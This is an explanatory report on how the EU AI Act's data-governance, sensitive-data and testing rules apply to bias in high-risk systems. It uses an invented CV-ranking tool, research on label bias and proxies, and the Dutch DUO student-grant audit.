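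| Point | What the provider examines | In the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | What the model predicts, and from which fields | Whether to predict an invitation or later success in the job; whether to use postcodes |
| (b) Origin | Where the data come from, and the original purpose of collecting any personal data | The records come from online application portals; applicants sent their CVs to get a job |
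| (c) Preparation | Labelling, cleaning, updating and merging | Software that extracts dates from CVs may fail on unusual layouts |
| (d) Assumptions | What the data should measure and represent | "Invited" stands for "suitable" |
| (e) Suitability | Whether enough of the right data exist | Only 4% of the records concern people over 55 |
| (f) Examination for bias | Biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination | Recruiters invited older applicants much less often |
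| (g) Measures | How to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | New reviewers reassess past decisions |
| (h) Gaps | Shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them | Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed |

The main problem in this case falls under point (d). The firm's data rest on the assumption that an invitation shows who was suitable, which is doubtful. A search for errors would not reveal this problem, because the records are accurate and recruiters did turn down the people marked "not invited".

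### What "sufficiently representative" means

Article 10(3) requires data to be relevant to the system's intended purpose, "sufficiently representative" for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Recital 67 applies the same standards to the labels. The Commission's 2021 proposal had required data to be representative, free of errors and complete without these qualifications, a standard hardly any large dataset meets.

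The final wording relaxes these standards in different ways. The provider must deal with errors and missing values "to the best extent possible", so it should be able to show which checks it ran and why it could not fix the remaining problems. On the natural reading, that phrase does not apply to representativeness, so if the data do not represent older applicants well enough for the tool's purpose, the provider cannot defend itself by arguing that such data were hard to find.

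The benchmark is the group of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Article 10(4) adds the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), takes a similar approach in its non-binding guide to Article 10, comparing the training data with the data the system will process in use. For the CV tool, the benchmark is applicants for jobs at retail chains, 16% of whom are over 55, rather than the general population. If the firm also sells the tool in another country, it has to consider whether school certificates and career patterns there differ from those in its archive. The firm may combine datasets to meet the standard, so it could add a second archive to make up for what the first one lacks.

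Some people over 55 may not apply because they expect a rejection. If the firm uses expected applicants as the benchmark, past discrimination then lowers the share of older people in both the benchmark and the training data. Article 10 does not specify how to deal with this. The firm could at least compare its 16% with the share of older people among jobseekers in the same occupations.

The Act also gives no percentage for "sufficiently", and the number of records needed depends on their use. Test data usually run short first. If the firm holds back a random tenth of its archive for testing, the test data will include about 160 people over 55, of whom recruiters invited about 16. Any estimate of the share of suitable older applicants the tool selects would be based on those 16 people and could be off by up to about 25 percentage points either way. Holding back half of the older applicants'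 records would reduce that margin to about 11 points but leave fewer for training.

### Detecting under-representation, label bias and proxies

The CV archive contains too few older applicants (under-representation), and the recruiters who labelled it may have been prejudiced against them (label bias). After the firm deletes the age field, the model can reproduce any such prejudice more easily if the remaining fields are close proxies for age. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure for each of these three problems.

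They measure under-representation by subtracting the disadvantaged group's share of the records from the advantaged group's share. In the CV archive, older people make up 4% of the records and everyone else 96%, a difference of 92 percentage points. Some difference is expected because older people are a minority of applicants. Among the expected applicants, the shares are 16% and 84%, a difference of 68 points, so the shortage in the archive is the remaining 24 points. The source of the data may explain this shortage. If the archive comes only from online portals and many older applicants handed in paper forms at a shop, the firm can fill the gap by adding those forms.

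Label bias is harder to establish. Recruiters invited 160 of the 1,600 applicants over 55 (10%) and 9,840 of the other 38,400 (25.6%). The difference alone does not prove prejudice, since the older applicants may have met the job requirements less often. To check, the firm can have reviewers reassess past applications with ages and dates hidden. For labels that rest on expert opinion, AESIA suggests double-blind review or assessment by several experts. Suppose such reviewers judge 400 of the 1,600 older applicants suitable, including all 160 whom recruiters invited. Then 240 of those 400 (60%) have the wrong label in the archive.

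Collecting more applications from older people may not solve both problems. The firm would need another 5,714 records to raise older people's share to 16%. The table shows what happens if those records come from the same recruiters.

| | Original archive | With 5,714 more records |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants over 55 | 1,600 of 40,000 (4%) | 7,314 of 45,714 (16%) |
| Applicants over 55 whom recruiters invited | 160 (10%) | 731 (10%) |
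| Other applicants whom recruiters invited | 9,840 of 38,400 (25.6%) | 9,840 of 38,400 (25.6%) |
| Suitable applicants over 55 with the wrong label | 240 | about 1,097 |

The data no longer has too few older applicants, but recruiters still invited only 10% of them. The model now has more than four times as many wrong labels to learn from. It can also estimate the low invitation rate more precisely, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.5. Reweighting the existing records by age alone would have much the same effect as duplicating them.

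Testing the tool on labels from the same archive would not reveal the problem either, because rejecting a suitable older applicant would count as correct whenever recruiters had also rejected that person. The firm therefore needs different labels, at least for its test data. These could be the reviewers' judgements or a later outcome, such as completing the trainee programme. But later outcomes exist only for people whom employers hired, so if they hired few older applicants, the firm will have little evidence about that group.

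AESIA gives the example of a title such as "Mrs", which discloses gender even after a developer has deleted the gender field. To detect such proxies, the firm can train a second model to predict a protected characteristic, such as whether an applicant is over 55, from all the other fields. Ceccon and colleagues score such a model by how often it ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the other fields reveal the group perfectly. A graduation year would probably push the score for age close to 1. The firm can then remove the most revealing field and repeat the test to see how much the remaining ones reveal.

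If the score is high, the firm has to consider whether each revealing field is justified, but it need not delete them all. Years of retail experience, for example, are related to age but may also matter for the job. To run the test, the firm also needs to know who belongs to the group. A CV usually shows age, but ethnicity is a special category of data, which the firm may collect for this purpose only under strict conditions.

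### How much each kind of bias matters

Ceccon and colleagues compared the three problems by adding bias to existing data. They used five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images, and trained simple statistical models on the tables and neural networks on the images. To simulate under-representation, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data. To simulate label bias, they changed the same proportions of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

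They then measured the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. A true positive rate is the share of a group's members with a favourable label, such as creditworthy borrowers, whom the model correctly identifies. The table gives each dataset's proxy score and this gap in percentage points. The figures for tabular datasets are the logistic regression results, and the last row is a simple average.

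| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Proxy score | No bias added | Whole group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, unmarried or divorced people | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| No reoffending, African Americans | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Low local crime rate, ethnic minorities | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
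| Employment, ethnic minorities | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin tumours, people with dark skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Average | | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 38.8 |

On average, removing the disadvantaged group entirely widened the gap by less than one point, while changing a fifth of its favourable labels widened it by six. Removing 80% of the group made almost no difference. In the income data, for instance, removing 80% of the women widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 9 points, and removing all of them widened it to 21. This is probably because the same fields predict the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so a model can learn most of the pattern from the larger one.

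Wrong labels did the most harm where proxies were strong, because a model can score women lower only if it can identify which records belong to women. In the employment data the model mostly could not distinguish the ethnic groups, so wrong labels lowered the true positive rates of both groups and the gap between them stayed small. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies from the income data one by one, wrong labels widened the gap less. The invented CV archive is the worse case, because 60% of its suitable older applicants have the wrong label and the dates on their CVs reveal their age.

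In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the labels changed, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out entirely than when it was included, although several of those differences were small compared with the variation between runs. This does not allow a provider to drop older people from its training data, since Article 10(3) requires representative data whatever the effect on fairness. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. They recommend keeping scarce records from disadvantaged groups for testing, and the CV example also has too few of these records for that purpose.

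The experiment is limited as evidence about recruitment because none of the datasets contains hiring decisions and most come from the United States. The "unbiased" test data were random samples of the original datasets, so any prejudice already in the labels remained and affected the measured gaps. Still, the contrast between missing records and wrong labels also appeared with other types of model and other measures of fairness.

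Ceccon and colleagues also looked for a way to detect label bias without reassessing any records. They trained a model on the existing labels and checked whether it separated favourable from unfavourable cases less well for the disadvantaged group. Their score averages two differences between the groups. The first is the difference in how well the model ranks cases within each group. The second is the difference in how often it ranks a favourable case from each group above an unfavourable case from the other. The score rose with the number of changed labels in nearly all the datasets, but stayed almost the same in the reoffending data.

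The data bias profile combines this score with those for under-representation and proxies. For unmarried people in the income data, the profile showed strong proxies and considerable label bias, and removing the strongest proxy reduced unfairness sharply. For the employment data, it showed little of either, and removing a proxy barely helped. The profile can therefore help a provider choose which remedy to try, but it has no thresholds that separate acceptable from excessive bias. It also doesn't distinguish prejudice from a real difference between groups. If recruiters consistently rejected a certain kind of CV, the resulting labels would be easy to predict, so the label score might miss the prejudice that a firm most needs to find. A provider would do better to use the profile to choose which records to reassess than to use it instead of reassessing them.

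### Official guidance, metrics and the draft standard

AESIA wrote its guide for a Spanish pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. The guide dates from December 2025, so it reproduces Article 10 as it stood before the Omnibus, but most of its advice concerns paragraphs that have hardly changed. According to the guide, providers must always measure data quality and analyse bias, while other steps, such as combining or sampling data, depend on the circumstances. To analyse bias, the provider should identify the likely sources of bias, measure their effect and then decide whether to treat them.

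The guide is most useful on routine checks. It recommends setting a required result for each check (such as 100% completeness for an essential field), naming the person responsible and keeping dated reports. It also warns that some groups may have more missing values than others. For example, if older applicants are more likely to use paper forms and the software that reads CVs often fails on scans of them, deleting incomplete records could remove mostly older applicants.

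The guide is weaker on label bias. Its main example is a system that recommends employees for promotion and learns from records of managers between 1900 and 2000, almost all of them men. AESIA describes these data as correct but imbalanced. They correctly record who was promoted, but probably not who deserved to be, because employers refused to promote many women for being women. A more balanced sample of the same decisions would still include those refusals. A provider that followed the example could therefore balance the numbers of men and women without correcting the labels.

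ETSI, one of the three official European standards organisations, has published formulas for checking data in *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), which defines 18 metrics and applies some of them to two public datasets. One, a NASA simulation of jet engines wearing out, scored 100% for accuracy and completeness, which is unsurprising for simulated data. It scored 75% for traceability because its documentation left some units of measurement unclear.

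The second was the 1994 American income data that Ceccon and colleagues also used, with 32,561 records. It scored 99.1% for completeness and 100% for both coverage and label quality. It did badly on privacy, since age, race, sex and country together could single out an individual, and it failed the test for "representation bias". About 30.6% of the men had high incomes but only 10.9% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.36, and ETSI treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias.

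Some of these metrics measure less than their names suggest. The one for representation bias compares outcomes and leaves out the share of women in the dataset, which is about a third. In the CV archive, the equivalent ratio is 0.39 both before and after the firm adds 5,714 records, so the metric would flag the labels but not the shortage of older people. The 100% for coverage shows only that each of the five census categories for race appears in the data at least once. For label quality, ETSI checked that 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 had the label "high income". They make up less than 0.5% of the records, and the check could not detect prejudice in any case.

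Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that the group that developed the metrics has also built an open-source tool to calculate them for any dataset. The tool is a convenient way to find duplicates and empty fields, but providers should not offer its scores as proof that they have examined their data for discrimination.

CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, are preparing a more authoritative text, the draft standard prEN 18284. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will cover design choices, data collection and data preparation, and define metrics and a method for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), James Davenport, who chairs the responsible working group, outlines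 the draft as it stood in June 2025. That version covered raw data and labels in separate chapters, each with a clause on removing bias, and so separated two problems that AESIA's example conflates.

The draft refers to a companion standard, prEN 18283, for how to assess bias in datasets and which measures to use. In 2025 Davenport was still asking for help with those measures. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, listed both documents as under development in July 2026. Until they are final, providers have to choose their own measures and be ready to defend the choice.

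### Building on a general-purpose model

A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose language model usually cannot see the text the model was trained on. The retailer would be in this position if it used a chatbot to score applicants. Article 10 does not directly address this situation. AESIA's guide extends the article to certain general-purpose models, but the article's wording covers only high-risk systems, so the duty falls on the firm that turns the model into a recruitment tool.

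The scope of that duty is uncertain. Article 10(1) applies the quality criteria to training, validation and test data "whenever such data sets are used". On a narrow reading, the firm is responsible only for data it uses itself. If it only wrote instructions for the language model, it would have to examine only its test data. But the finished tool still depends on a trained model, and this reading would let firms avoid most of Article 10 by buying a model instead of building one. A broad reading would make the firm responsible for the original training data as well, which it cannot inspect.

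A workable position between the two is for the firm to examine all the data it controls, obtain what information it can about the rest, and record what remains unknown as a gap under point (h), together with its plan for dealing with it. This fits point (h), which requires providers to identify shortcomings in the data and say how they can address them. The firm would still have to look for bias when a supplier keeps information secret.

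The firm can start with the information that Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, and tell firms that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the second duty unless the models pose a systemic risk. These documents may show, for example, that most of the text came from American websites, but not whether the model ranks a 58-year-old below an equally qualified 35-year-old.

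If the firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own archive, those records are training data and Article 10 applies to them in full. Fine-tuning on the recruiters' decisions would teach the model to prefer younger applicants, even if its original training data were balanced.

The firm's test data have to provide most of the evidence. Davenport's outline particularly emphasises that they must be independent of the training data, which is hard to guarantee when the training data are secret. A language model may already have learned from well-known public datasets such as the 1994 income data, so a good result on them proves little. Unpublished applications make a safer test, and a firm that does no training of its own can use its whole archive for testing. In the invented example, the archive would include all 400 older applicants whom the reviewers judged suitable. That is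 enough to estimate the percentage of them the tool selects, to within about 5 percentage points.

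## When sensitive data may be used to look for bias

A tester has to know each applicant's ethnic origin to find out whether a CV-ranking tool places applicants of one origin lower than others. Employers often lack this data, and Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits them from collecting it. A tool that does not use ethnic origin can still discriminate through proxies such as postcodes, and van Bekkum points out that identifying those proxies also requires ethnicity data. A company that obeys the ban may therefore discriminate without being able to detect it.

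### Why race differs from gender and age

Article 9 protects "special categories" of personal data. They include four of the six characteristics in the equality directives: racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability (as health data) and sexual orientation. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the firm behind the invented CV-ranking tool can compare women with men, or older applicants with younger ones, without needing an exception to Article 9.

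The firm still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and a specific purpose. Applicants sent their CVs to get a job, so the firm has to justify using the CVs to test software. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for bias. But that duty binds the firm only from December 2027. Before then, the firm would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which gives applicants a right to object. If many applicants objected, the remaining data might no longer be representative.

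To use data on ethnic origin, the firm needs both a legal basis and an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is valid only if people give it freely, and job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Article 9(2)(g) provides another where EU or national law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The AI Act became such a law in 2024 through its Article 10(5). In July 2026 the Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which covers more organisations.

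### Strict necessity and the six conditions

Article 4a(1) allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data "exceptionally", and only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). The Court of Justice has applied strict necessity in other data protection cases. In *Schecke* (2010), it partly annulled EU rules on publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, because the legislators could have chosen a less intrusive measure. Van Bekkum concludes from this case law that a provider must define precisely which biases it is looking for and how it will look for them, and should use a sample if that is enough.

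Suppose the invented firm suspects that its tool shortlists 10% of applicants from one ethnic minority and 20% of everyone else. A sample of about 200 people from each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, by the usual statistical formula, so it could hardly justify recording the ethnicity of all 40,000 people in its archive. But if the minority makes up 5% of applicants, the firm has to ask about 4,000 people to find 200 from that minority. To detect a smaller difference, between 15% and 20%, it needs about 900 people from each group. How much data is "strictly necessary" therefore depends on how small a disparity the firm wants to detect, and the Act does not specify how small that should be.

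The firm must also meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

| Point | Condition | What the invented firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Assess the alternatives before collecting anything |
| (b) | Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under code numbers, apart from names and CVs, and block its use in other products |
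| (c) | Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality | Authorise a few testers, bind them to secrecy and log each access |
| (d) | No transfer to other parties and no access for them | Give customers results for whole groups, never an individual's ethnicity |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before collection |
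| (f) | Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Add these reasons to the processing records that the GDPR requires |

The rest of the GDPR continues to apply, including its requirement that data be accurate. It is unclear what accuracy means for ethnicity. The firm could let people describe themselves or sort them by fixed criteria such as their parents' birthplace, and the two methods may put the same person in different groups. Van Bekkum thinks human rights law permits both but knows of no established best practice.

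### Deployers and other AI systems

Article 4a(2) extends the permission, with the same six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Under the old Article 10(5), the invented retailer could not have used this permission to record its applicants' ethnicity, even to check a tool it suspected of discriminating.

The old rule also covered only high-risk systems. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that the dating app Breeze had to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps are not on the high-risk list, so, as van Bekkum notes, Article 10(5) did not allow Breeze to process the ethnicity data it needed to do this. Article 4a(2) can now allow such processing.

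The new paragraph may give deployers more freedom than the providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum read Article 10(5) as covering only bias in the datasets used for development, and therefore not continuous monitoring of a system in use. That reading is still possible for Article 4a(1), which refers to the same two points of Article 10, but Article 4a(2) is not confined to datasets. The retailer could therefore examine its actual shortlists, including any bias its recruiters introduce when they add CVs by hand, while the firm that built the tool might not be allowed to. To deal with this, the retailer could run the test and send the firm only totals for each group.

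Paragraph 2 expressly creates no duty to look for bias. An organisation with no legal obligation to test cannot use one as its legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, which makes a basis harder to find. A private employer would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, and a public authority on its public task. The lack of a duty also discourages testing, because an employer that tests must meet the six conditions and may produce evidence against itself. Discrimination law applies whether or not an employer tests, but one that never tests may not know that it is breaking that law.

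### The dispute over widening the permission

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justified the extension by noting that systems outside the high-risk list can discriminate too. But it also lowered the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions, responded in January 2026. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported the extension in principle but raised objections about its limits. They accepted that undetected bias may do wider harm than the processing needed to find it, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete.

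| | Commission's proposal | Joint opinion | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for providers of high-risk systems | "Necessary" | "Strictly necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Standard for everyone else | "Necessary and proportionate" | "Strictly necessary" | "Strictly necessary" |
| Which biases count outside high-risk systems | Unclear | Only those that pose a sufficiently serious risk | Those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |
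| Is there a new duty to test? | Unclear | The law should say | No |
| Examples outside the high-risk list | None | The law should give some | Tools that score applications for permits and licences |

The final text follows the joint opinion on most points, but it does not require a sufficiently serious risk. Its test is whether a bias is likely to harm fundamental rights, which can be met even if the harm is small. A shopping app could perhaps argue that it needs its customers' ethnicity to check its discounts for bias, and strict necessity would then be the main obstacle. The EDPB and EDPS also maintained that data protection authorities would mainly supervise such processing, so a provider may answer to one authority for how it used the data and to another for how well it looked for bias.

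Civil-society groups objected to the wider package. The Commission had carried out no impact assessment, on the grounds that its amendments were technical. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning and accused the Commission of using a procedure meant for minor changes to weaken existing standards. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) also described the changes as important, but stressed that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. Disabled people have an interest on both sides of this dispute, because testing for such bias may require data about their health.

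The criticism of the procedure has some merit. The proposal lowered a legal standard for processing sensitive data, which is more than a technical change, and later negotiations restored it.

### What a provider must consider first

Condition (a) requires a provider to rule out other data before it uses sensitive data. None of the main alternatives works for every test.

**Synthetic data** are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. To produce realistic records that include ethnicity, a developer usually needs a real sample that includes it, so the developer may need the exception anyway, as van Bekkum notes. A provider can avoid this by writing pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. These pairs show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it disadvantages real applicants because of where they live or which schools they attended.

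The GDPR does not apply to anonymised data, which can no longer be linked to a person. Deleting the name from a CV is rarely enough, because the employers and dates may still identify the applicant. A firm could anonymise a table that shows only scores and ethnic groups, but someone would first have to match each person's score with their ethnicity. Anonymisation therefore works best when another organisation already holds the ethnicity data lawfully.

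The firm could pay a panel of several hundred volunteers to provide a CV and state their ethnicity. Because they would not be applying for a job, their consent would be more clearly voluntary than an applicant's, and with valid explicit consent the firm would not need Article 4a. But volunteers may differ from real applicants. For example, people who distrust employers because of past discrimination may be less willing to take part.

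Guessing people's ethnicity from their names looks less intrusive than asking them, but it probably does not avoid Article 9. In *OT* (2022), a case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that information from which someone's sexual orientation can be deduced, such as a partner's name, falls within the special categories of data. A list of guessed ethnicities very likely does too.

Wrong guesses also tend to hide bias. Suppose 200 of the retailer's 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the tool shortlists 20 of them (10%) and 180 of the other 800 (22.5%). Software that guesses from surnames correctly identifies 70% of the minority and wrongly assigns 5% of the others to it. If these errors are unrelated to who is shortlisted, the measured rates will be 12.8% and 21.6%, a gap of 8.8 percentage points instead of 12.5. Surnames are more useful for testing a suspicion that recruiters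 themselves judged people by their names.

A national statistics office may be able to provide aggregate statistics showing how many people of each origin are in a group, without revealing any individual's origin. Population figures for each postcode are usually not good enough, because the people who apply for a job or a grant may differ from their neighbours. The office has to produce figures for the group that the system assessed, as it did in the Dutch student-grant case.

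### The Dutch student-grant audit

The Dutch education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a formula to help decide whom to check for false claims. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the formula scored more than 350,000 students. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents, but it did not use ethnic origin.

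Officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud (DutchNews.nl, 2024). Journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students and found that 97% of their 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities. This was a strong warning sign of bias but didn't measure it, since students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of everyone DUO checked. The accounting firm PwC then confirmed that DUO's investigations often targeted students with a migration background. The evidence still rested on surnames and estimates rather than hard figures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

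Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, gave Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, the missing totals by origin for grant recipients in five years between 2014 and 2022. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* used these to follow groups of students beyond the risk score, through officials' manual selection, home visits, findings of misuse and appeals. It found that students of non-European descent received more visits than others even when their risk scores were low. The formula was therefore not the only source of the disparity, and testing its scores alone would have missed part of it.

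Holstege and colleagues later examined whether auditors could have found the bias without any data on origin. They used a program, described below, and records of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019.

1. It puts all students in one cluster and records whether the formula classed each as high-risk.
2. It finds the cluster in which this result varies most and splits it in two, grouping students with similar characteristics.
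3. It repeats the second step a set number of times.
4. It uses students it has not yet seen to test whether the cluster with the highest share of high-risk students really differs from the rest, with a correction for making several comparisons.

The cluster with the highest share contained more vocational students, more who lived near their parents, and relatively more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. The official figures had shown the same groups to be at a disadvantage. But DUO's formula itself gave extra points for vocational education and living near one's parents, so the program largely detected rules that were already in the formula. Only the figures from Statistics Netherlands showed that those rules affected students of non-European origin most. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, not as a replacement for a test with data on origin. A provider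 could use it to decide which groups to investigate.

In 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. That November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's criteria had no objective justification, that the formula was discriminatory and that the processing of personal data was therefore unlawful, according to the IT news site Computable. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had also failed to evaluate how the formula worked. Data protection law made it harder to look for the discrimination but also gave the authority grounds to condemn it. DUO cannot blame the whole failure on missing data, because the official figures that eventually exposed the disparity did not require it to record any student's origin.

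Article 4a might not have helped DUO anyway, because it covers AI systems and models, and a formula with three fixed factors written by people is probably neither. The case also does not show that official statistics can always replace sensitive data. Statistics offices in other countries may not have comparable records. "Non-European migration background" is a broad category based on country of birth and origin, and under *Jyske Finans* country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. Totals can reveal a disparity, but many methods of correcting a model require the developer to know each person's group.

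### Outside auditors and later tests

Condition (d), which forbids access by "other parties", could make independent audits difficult. Read literally, it prevents a provider from showing individual records to an outside auditor. That reading would also prevent the provider from storing the records with a cloud company, which the legislators can hardly have intended. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, meaning organisations that handle data for someone else and on their instructions. If "other parties" has the same meaning, a provider can hire an auditor as a processor, although an auditor who must follow the provider's instructions is less independent. But the legislators used a different phrase, and the Act does not define it.

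Auditors can sometimes test a system without being given sensitive records. In the DUO case, the statistics office gave the auditors totals. An auditor could also write the test program, have the provider run it and receive only the results for each group, but would then have to trust that the provider used the right data. A volunteer panel avoids the problem if its members explicitly consent to the auditor seeing their data. The objection is therefore strongest against audits meant to check whether the provider's own records can be trusted.

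The deletion rule in condition (e) creates a different problem, because a provider that later changes its tool may need to test it again. The provider cannot know that it has corrected a bias until it has repeated the test, so it may reasonably keep the data until then, unless the retention period ends first. Once it has deleted the data, it needs a new sample for each new round of testing, which means asking more people about their ethnicity.

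New samples reflect the people who are applying now, but they make it harder to compare versions of the tool. If the gap between groups shrinks from 12 points to 8, the tool may have improved or the applicants may have changed. The firm can check whether the tool improved by keeping the old version and running both on the new sample. It may also keep its test program and group totals, as long as these do not identify anyone. Van Bekkum adds that a provider may create synthetic or anonymised data from the sample before deleting it.

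None of this allows an inspector or a court to repeat the original test years later. They would have to rely on the totals and the description of the method that the firm kept.

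## Testing the system's outputs across groups

A model may rank women or older people too low even after its provider has examined the training data, because it can learn patterns that nobody noticed. Article 9 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, and earlier in development where appropriate. Article 9(8) requires them to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of qualified women whom a tool selects, and a threshold is the result it will accept. If a provider chose these after seeing the results, it could pick whichever made its system look best.

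*It's complicated* (2025) contrasts Article 10, on bias in input data, with Article 15(4), which addresses biased outputs only where a system keeps learning after sale and may learn from its own results. Providers of other high-risk systems could still hardly meet two further requirements without examining outputs for bias. Article 9 requires them to identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, and under Annex IV their technical documentation must state the metrics they used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts".

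Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article gives a figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points to a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, specifies no acceptable levels, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN. Equinet's guide for national equality bodies, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), lists ambiguous thresholds among the open challenges for these bodies.

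### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the firm behind the hypothetical CV-ranking tool tests it on 2,000 applications that were not used in training. Independent reviewers have judged each applicant qualified or unqualified, and everyone the tool scores above a fixed cut-off counts as selected.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Qualified | 600 (50%) | 320 (40%) |
| Qualified and selected | 480 | 208 |
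| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 48 |

The tool assesses 83% of all applicants correctly, 85% of the men and 80% of the women. These figures combine two kinds of error, overlooking qualified people and selecting unqualified ones. The common fairness measures separate them. In the formulas below, S = 1 means the tool selects someone, Q = 1 means the person is qualified, and G is the person's group, men (m) or women (w).

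- **Demographic parity** requires equal selection rates: P(S = 1 | G = m) = P(S = 1 | G = w).
- **Equal opportunity** requires equal true positive rates: P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = m) = P(S = 1 | Q = 1, G = w).
- **Predictive equality** requires equal false positive rates, meaning that the tool selects the same share of unqualified people in each group: P(S = 1 | Q = 0, G = m) = P(S = 1 | Q = 0, G = w).
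- **Predictive parity** requires equal precision, meaning that a selected person is equally likely to be qualified in either group: P(Q = 1 | S = 1, G = m) = P(Q = 1 | S = 1, G = w).

The first three appear in a technical report on AI bias by the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2023). The report also covers equalised odds, which combines equal opportunity and predictive equality.

| Measure | Men | Women | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
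|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 540 of 1,200 (45%) | 256 of 800 (32%) | 13 | 9 to 17 |
| True positive rate | 480 of 600 (80%) | 208 of 320 (65%) | 15 | 9 to 21 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 600 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) | 0 | −4 to 4 |
| Precision | 480 of 540 (89%) | 208 of 256 (81%) | 8 | 2 to 13 |

The firm checks whether the gap in true positive rates could be due to chance by dividing it by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically varies between samples. The tool selects 688 of the 920 qualified applicants, or 74.8%. The standard error is √(0.748 × 0.252 × (1/600 + 1/320)), about 3 percentage points, so the gap is five standard errors wide. If the tool treated qualified men and women alike, a gap that large would occur less than once in a million tests. The gaps in selection rates and precision are 5.8 and 2.9 standard errors wide, respectively, so chance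 is unlikely to explain either.

The 13-point gap in selection rates has two parts. Six points come from the tool missing women whom the reviewers judged qualified. If it found 80% of these women, as it does of the qualified men, it would select 48 more women and their selection rate would rise to 38%. The remaining 7 points come from the reviewers having judged fewer women qualified.

These results are for a single cut-off, at which the tool selects 40% of applicants. The invented retailer's recruiters read only the top 20%, and the gaps may be wider or narrower at that cut-off. The firm should therefore repeat the calculation at the cut-offs its customers are likely to use.

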